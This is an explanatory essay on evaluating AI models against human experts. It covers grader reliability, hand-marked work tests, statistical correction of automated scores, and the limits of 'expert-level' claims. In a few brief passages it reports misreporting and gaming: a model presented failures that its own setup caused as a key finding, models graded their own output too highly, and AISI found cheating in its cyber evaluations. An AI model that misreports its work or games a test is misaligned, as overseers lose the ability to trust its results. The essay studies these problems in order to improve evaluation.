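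### How far experts agree with each other

A grader can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree among themselves. If a single expert's ratings have an intraclass correlation of r and the rest of the variance is random error, even a perfect grader would correlate with those ratings at only √r. If r is 0.5, that limit is about 0.71. A grader that reached 0.70 would score almost as high as a perfect one, and nobody could tell from these ratings whether it was actually slightly better or worse.

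In FUSE, disagreement among the experts isn't the main problem. Their agreement of 0.85 on harm limits the grader's possible agreement with them to about 0.92, far above its actual 0.63, so most of the shortfall must come from the grader. The comparison is rough because one figure describes agreement on scores and the other agreement on order.

The limit matters more in GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional work tasks. Professionals compare a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better. OpenAI also built an automated grader to make the same judgement. It agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time, while two professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

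The grader could score higher than 71%, so the five-point gap makes it look closer to a professional than it is. For simplicity, assume that every comparison has one right verdict and that professionals make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree 71% of the time if each is right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A perfect grader would agree with a professional 82% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a grader that agrees 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it makes around 25 mistakes per hundred comparisons, against the professionals' 18.

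The calculation could overrate or underrate the grader, because some tasks may have no right verdict. For example, one client might want a short report and another a thorough one. When professionals disagree for reasons like that, adding raters or improving the grader will not produce a single correct score, and the most informative result is how the verdicts split.

### What hand marking finds

Experts who read the work can also notice faults that nobody programmed the automated grader to check for. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, then compared the results of automated tests with human review of the same code. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but the reviewers found that none of the passing solutions were good enough to add to the project without changes, because of problems such as missing tests, missing documentation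 and poor code quality.

METR estimated that a person would need about half an hour to fix a solution that passed the tests, roughly a third of the time the whole task would have taken. The test-based score therefore measured how often the model produced a useful draft, but readers could easily have mistaken it for how often the model finished the job. The sample was small and the model is now old, so the 38% and the zero are weak evidence about current systems. Tests can also pass code that is wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* cites work that added tests to SWE-bench and exposed incorrect fixes that the original tests had accepted.

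Epoch AI has tested AI models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The researchers marked the results against rubrics of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

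Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level still fails, because an employee who submitted it would have to revise it. The requirements that a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a text limit for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report with findings would have passed this work. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information into the chart that it didn't communicate anything clearly.

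The standard can also show when a task is ready to automate. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

Hong reported the second round in November. Its hand-marked results separated Claude Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on automated benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Both fell short of the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

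A difference of 17 points is large, but it comes from one organisation's tasks and its own staff's idea of good work. If the gap between the models varied by 25 points from task to task, the standard error over 11 tasks, the number in the first round, would be about 7.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from a couple of points to over 30. The result is therefore better evidence that models with equal scores on automated benchmarks can produce work of clearly unequal quality than of how much better one model is. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem when a model is used as a grader.

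METR has started to test judgement directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks, relevant to AI research, whose results no program can check. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade, and automated benchmarks are also easiest to build for those tasks. Scores on such benchmarks may therefore rise faster than ability on work that needs a person to judge it. "Useful to METR's staff" is a demanding standard that many human researchers might also fail at the first attempt, so a human baseline on the same task would make the result easier to interpret.

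### Correcting an automated score with a small expert sample

Experts can't mark every answer, but testers can use a random sample that experts have marked to estimate the automated grader's error. Suppose the grader is a language model, and it passes 70% of 2,000 answers from the model being tested. Experts mark 200 of the 2,000, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
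|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 114 | 26 | 140 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The grader passed 140 of the 200 and the experts passed 120, so the grader's bias is 20/200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from the automated score gives a corrected score of 60%.

The bias is an estimate, so its uncertainty adds to that of the corrected score. For each answer, the difference between the two verdicts is 1 (only the grader passed it), −1 (only the experts did) or 0. The average squared difference is 32/200, or 0.16, and subtracting the square of the average difference, 0.01, gives a variance of 0.15. The standard error of the bias is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points. The automated score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or 1.0 point. The corrected score therefore has a standard error of √(2.7² + 1.0²), or about 2.9 points, and a 95% interval from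 roughly 54% to 66%.

The uncorrected score of 70% would have had an interval of about two points either side, which looks far more precise than the corrected interval but lies entirely above it.

The gain over using the experts' marks alone is modest. Their 200 marks also give 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Without the grader, the experts would have to mark about 280 answers to reduce the standard error to 2.9 points, so the 2,000 automated verdicts added about as much precision as 80 more expert marks. The grader's inconsistency, rather than the size of its bias, limits the gain. If it had wrongly passed 20 answers in the sample and never wrongly failed one, the bias would still have been 10 points, but the combined standard error would have dropped to about 2.3 points, equivalent to using 430 expert marks alone.

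The sample has to be random. If the experts had checked only the 60 answers that the grader marked wrong, they would have found six that were correct and raised the estimate from 70% to 73%, further from the true value.

Each model also needs its own sample, since the grader may give higher marks to one model's style than to another's. If a second model has an automated score of 68% and the grader's bias for it is only 2 points, its corrected score is 66%, and it overtakes the first model by six points. With a similar sample, though, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points, so the order is still uncertain. Settling it would take several hundred more expert marks for each model.

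The correction brings the automated score into line with the experts' marking, including any mistakes in it. If the experts don't have time to spot a dropped factor of two, the corrected score will also give credit to answers with that error. Having a second expert independently mark part of the sample would show how often the two disagree, but not the mistakes they both make.

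## What a calibrated score allows one to claim

Even a score with a checked answer key and a careful human baseline can mislead if someone sums it up badly. "Expert-level" might mean that experts found the questions hard, that the model outscored some experts, or that it could replace an expert at work. The table lists four common claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Inference it makes | Usual gap |
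|---|---|---|---|
| "Scores 81%" | A checked key and marker, and stated test conditions | The model would score about the same if tested again in the same way | Another harness or computing budget gives another score |
| "Solves items experts rate hard" | Ratings from experts who hadn't seen the models' results, and enough hard items | Items that experts call hard are hard for people | The ratings may be wrong, or the model may have found a shortcut |
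| "Matches the experts tested on these items" | Relevant experts' results on the same items, under comparable conditions | These experts are typical, and both sides had a fair chance | Few experts, often with little time |
| "Can do an expert's job" | Trials on the work itself, judged by people who would use the results | The trials cover what the job involves | Benchmark items leave out much of the job |

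Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. A model can match experts on items that nobody finds hard, which doesn't show that it can solve hard ones. It can also solve a fifth of the items that experts rate hard and still do worse than the experts who attempt them, if they solve half.

The step to the last claim is the largest. Passing an exam on tax law doesn't show that a tax adviser can work out which facts a client has left out, because the exam states all the facts.

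### Placing people on the Epoch index

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index don't by themselves show how AI models compare with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add that comparison in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, published in March 2026. The Lab collected human scores on each benchmark from the literature and added groups of people to the database as if they were AI models. The software then estimated an ability for each group. These estimates come from the single-scale version of the analysis, which leaves out the eight benchmarks that people find easy.

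| Group | Estimated ability | Human scores behind it | When models reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% | Nearly reached |
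| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH level 5 90% | Forecast: October 2027 |

(MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, ScienceQA covers school science, OSWorld tests computer use, and GeoBench tests working out where a photograph was taken. The Lab also lists a TriviaQA score for average people, although it says it removed that benchmark.)

The dates come from a straight line through the scores of the top three models at each point in time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same ability as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had an ability of 2.81. On Epoch AI's current index, GPT-6 Astra is 16 points above GPT-5. That gap is very roughly 0.6 on the Lab's scale, which would put GPT-6 Astra above the committee but below the top performers.

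### Whether "domain expert" is the right label

The domain expert level is based on three scores. Two are measured results from experts on GPQA Diamond, and the third, 89.8% on MMLU, is an estimate from the MMLU paper. Without that estimate, "domain expert" would mean only a score of about 75% on GPQA Diamond.

The higher GPQA score is also inflated, because these same specialists' correct answers helped decide which questions went into the Diamond set. PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited separately scored 69.7%. The same selection pulled the generalists' score down to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The index's formula does not correct for guessing, so on this benchmark alone, someone who guessed at random would get a slightly higher ability rating than the skilled generalists.

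The levels above domain expert are no better supported. The committee level's FrontierMath score pools the answers of all eight teams in Epoch AI's competition, and its PRBench figure is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test score. The top performer level is based on one leading GeoBench player and one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This makes the forecast fragile. The Lab gives a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but notes that the interval ignores uncertainty about the top performers' own level. On the Lab's dates, models gain about 0.8 in ability a year, so an error of 0.4 in that level would move the crossing by about six months, outside the interval. Such an error is easy to make, because if the two people had scored 95% instead of 90%, one more right answer in every 20, their estimated ability on a benchmark with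 a slope of 1 would be 0.75 higher and the forecast about 11 months later.

The ranking of the groups depends on which tests each group took. When the Lab put the eight easy benchmarks back in, average people ranked above domain experts because most of average people's scores came from those tests. The Lab then assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should have.

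The Lab acknowledges most of these limits. It says that most groups have only two to four scores, from studies that differed in number of participants, incentives, time limits and tools. It wants researchers to test experts on easy and medium benchmarks and average people on hard ones, which would help a lot. It also warns that a model that scores at domain expert level can't necessarily replace an expert, since benchmarks leave out ambiguity, social context and long, iterative work.

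One reader objected that the claims couldn't be true because average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. Domenech, a research fellow at the Lab, replied that real experts had taken these benchmarks, with limited time, and done worse than leading models. That reasonably supports "matches the experts tested on these items" for GPQA Diamond, but not for MMLU or PRBench, where the figures aren't experts' test results. Most people who read "domain expert" will also probably think of the job, where the evidence is much less favourable. Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

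### Cyber tasks graded by years of experience

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, assigns human levels to tasks rather than to models. In most of its narrow cyber tasks, a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the levels for the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time.

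| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained how the UK institute had set these levels for an earlier suite of 47 tasks, which they used to test OpenAI's o1. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed a level for each skill it required, and one in-house researcher then adjusted the levels to make them consistent. For the 15 tasks from a public competition, the reviewers also knew how contestants had done. The levels were therefore mainly difficulty ratings, and the report warned that the tasks might not reflect how people at each level really work. A direct check would be to have apprentices attempt some expert-level tasks; if they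 solved many, the label would be too high.

Models have advanced through these levels quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

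Expert-level results can be very uncertain because there are so few tasks. If a model solves six of the eight tasks in the July subset, its true success rate on similar tasks could be from about 35% to 97%. A captured flag also isn't always evidence of the intended skill, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Each narrow task tests skills in isolation, so 73% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could do 73% of an expert's work. AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, are closer to that work. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, but the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

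In the latest result, from December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. The range simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

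If a model can take over a poorly defended network even some of the time, a government has enough reason to tell companies to install their security updates. It doesn't need to show that the model can do an expert's whole job. An employer who wants to replace a security team needs much stronger evidence.

### A statement to replace "expert-level reasoning"

The meaning of a label tends to change as people repeat it. The summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice level as under one year of experience, but the report's glossary gives one to three years. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes an expert-level task as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", but the report gives over 10 years.

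The word "expert" can also cover a mixed group. AISI's report compares models with "PhD-level experts" in biology and chemistry, but the baseline also included people AISI considered equivalent, such as professionals with at least four years in biosecurity policy. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions. The report describes models as exceeding this baseline by up to 60%, which is a relative increase, so the best model scored about 61%.

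AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is also a good example of a careful claim. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It limits this estimate to AISI's own test setup, tasks similar to those in its suite, and a maximum of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task. It states that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

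The token limit makes a big difference to measured time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising it to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A report that left out the limit could give either figure for the same models.

Suppose a developer wants to announce that Model X shows "expert-level reasoning in chemistry". Here is an invented statement with the details a reader would need:

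> On 120 unpublished chemistry questions with short answers, Model X got 71% right on its first attempt (95% interval 63% to 79%). Eighteen chemists with doctorates and at least two years' research experience each attempted 40 questions in their own specialism, and averaged 62% (53% to 71%). The model led by 9 points (−3 to 21). The chemists had 30 minutes per question and could search the web but not use AI. The model could also search the web and use up to 2 million tokens per question. Before seeing any results, three other chemists rated every question's difficulty from 1 to 5 (single-rater ICC 0.68), and two more worked out the answers independently to check the answer key. The questions range from second-year undergraduate work to current research, but only 22 have the top difficulty rating. They don't test laboratory work, extended writing or the choice of research problems.

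The word "reasoning" is gone, because marking final answers doesn't show how the model reached them. "Expert-level" has become a comparison with 18 chemists who had half an hour per question. The model could be slightly worse than such chemists or much better, so the developer can't yet say that it outperforms them. The developer also can't say much about how the model does on research-level questions. If the model solved 10 of the 22 hardest, its true success rate on questions like them could be from about 24% to 68%.

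Few people will read a statement that long, so the developer also needs a short version, such as "Model X answered short chemistry questions about as well as 18 chemists with doctorates who had half an hour for each." This is hardly longer than the original claim and much harder to misunderstand. The checklist by Wei and colleagues gives more detail on describing the human baseline in the full report.

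### When calibration makes weak evidence look strong

A comparison with experts is more persuasive than a plain number because everyone has some idea of what an expert is. That is a risk if the comparison is weak. Readers who see that GPT-5 has an ability of 2.81 will probably ask what that means, but if they read that models overtook domain experts in May 2025, they may not ask which experts, or how many tests those experts took.

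Error bars can make this worse. To calculate its intervals, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab followed Ho and colleagues and measured how far an ability could shift before the fit's total error rose by 5%. It presents the result as a 95% confidence interval, but nothing links 5% more error to 95% confidence, so a correct interval could be wider or narrower. The fit also gives one medallist's score the same weight as an average over thousands of people.

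Each further conversion of a score adds apparent precision. Ho and colleagues use a formula to convert ability into a time horizon. Applied to the Lab's human groups, whose scale is roughly the same, it gives domain experts about 2 hours, average people 5 seconds and top performers over 3,000 hours. The figure for average people is plainly absurd, and the figure for domain experts deserves no more trust, even though it looks reasonable, because it comes from the same calculation.

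When the human data are this limited, it is better to report the raw scores. A developer can give the model's score on GPQA Diamond next to the 69.7% that OpenAI's recruits achieved, and describe those recruits. If only three specialists attempted a benchmark, their separate scores are more informative than an average labelled "expert level", because readers can see how much the specialists differed.
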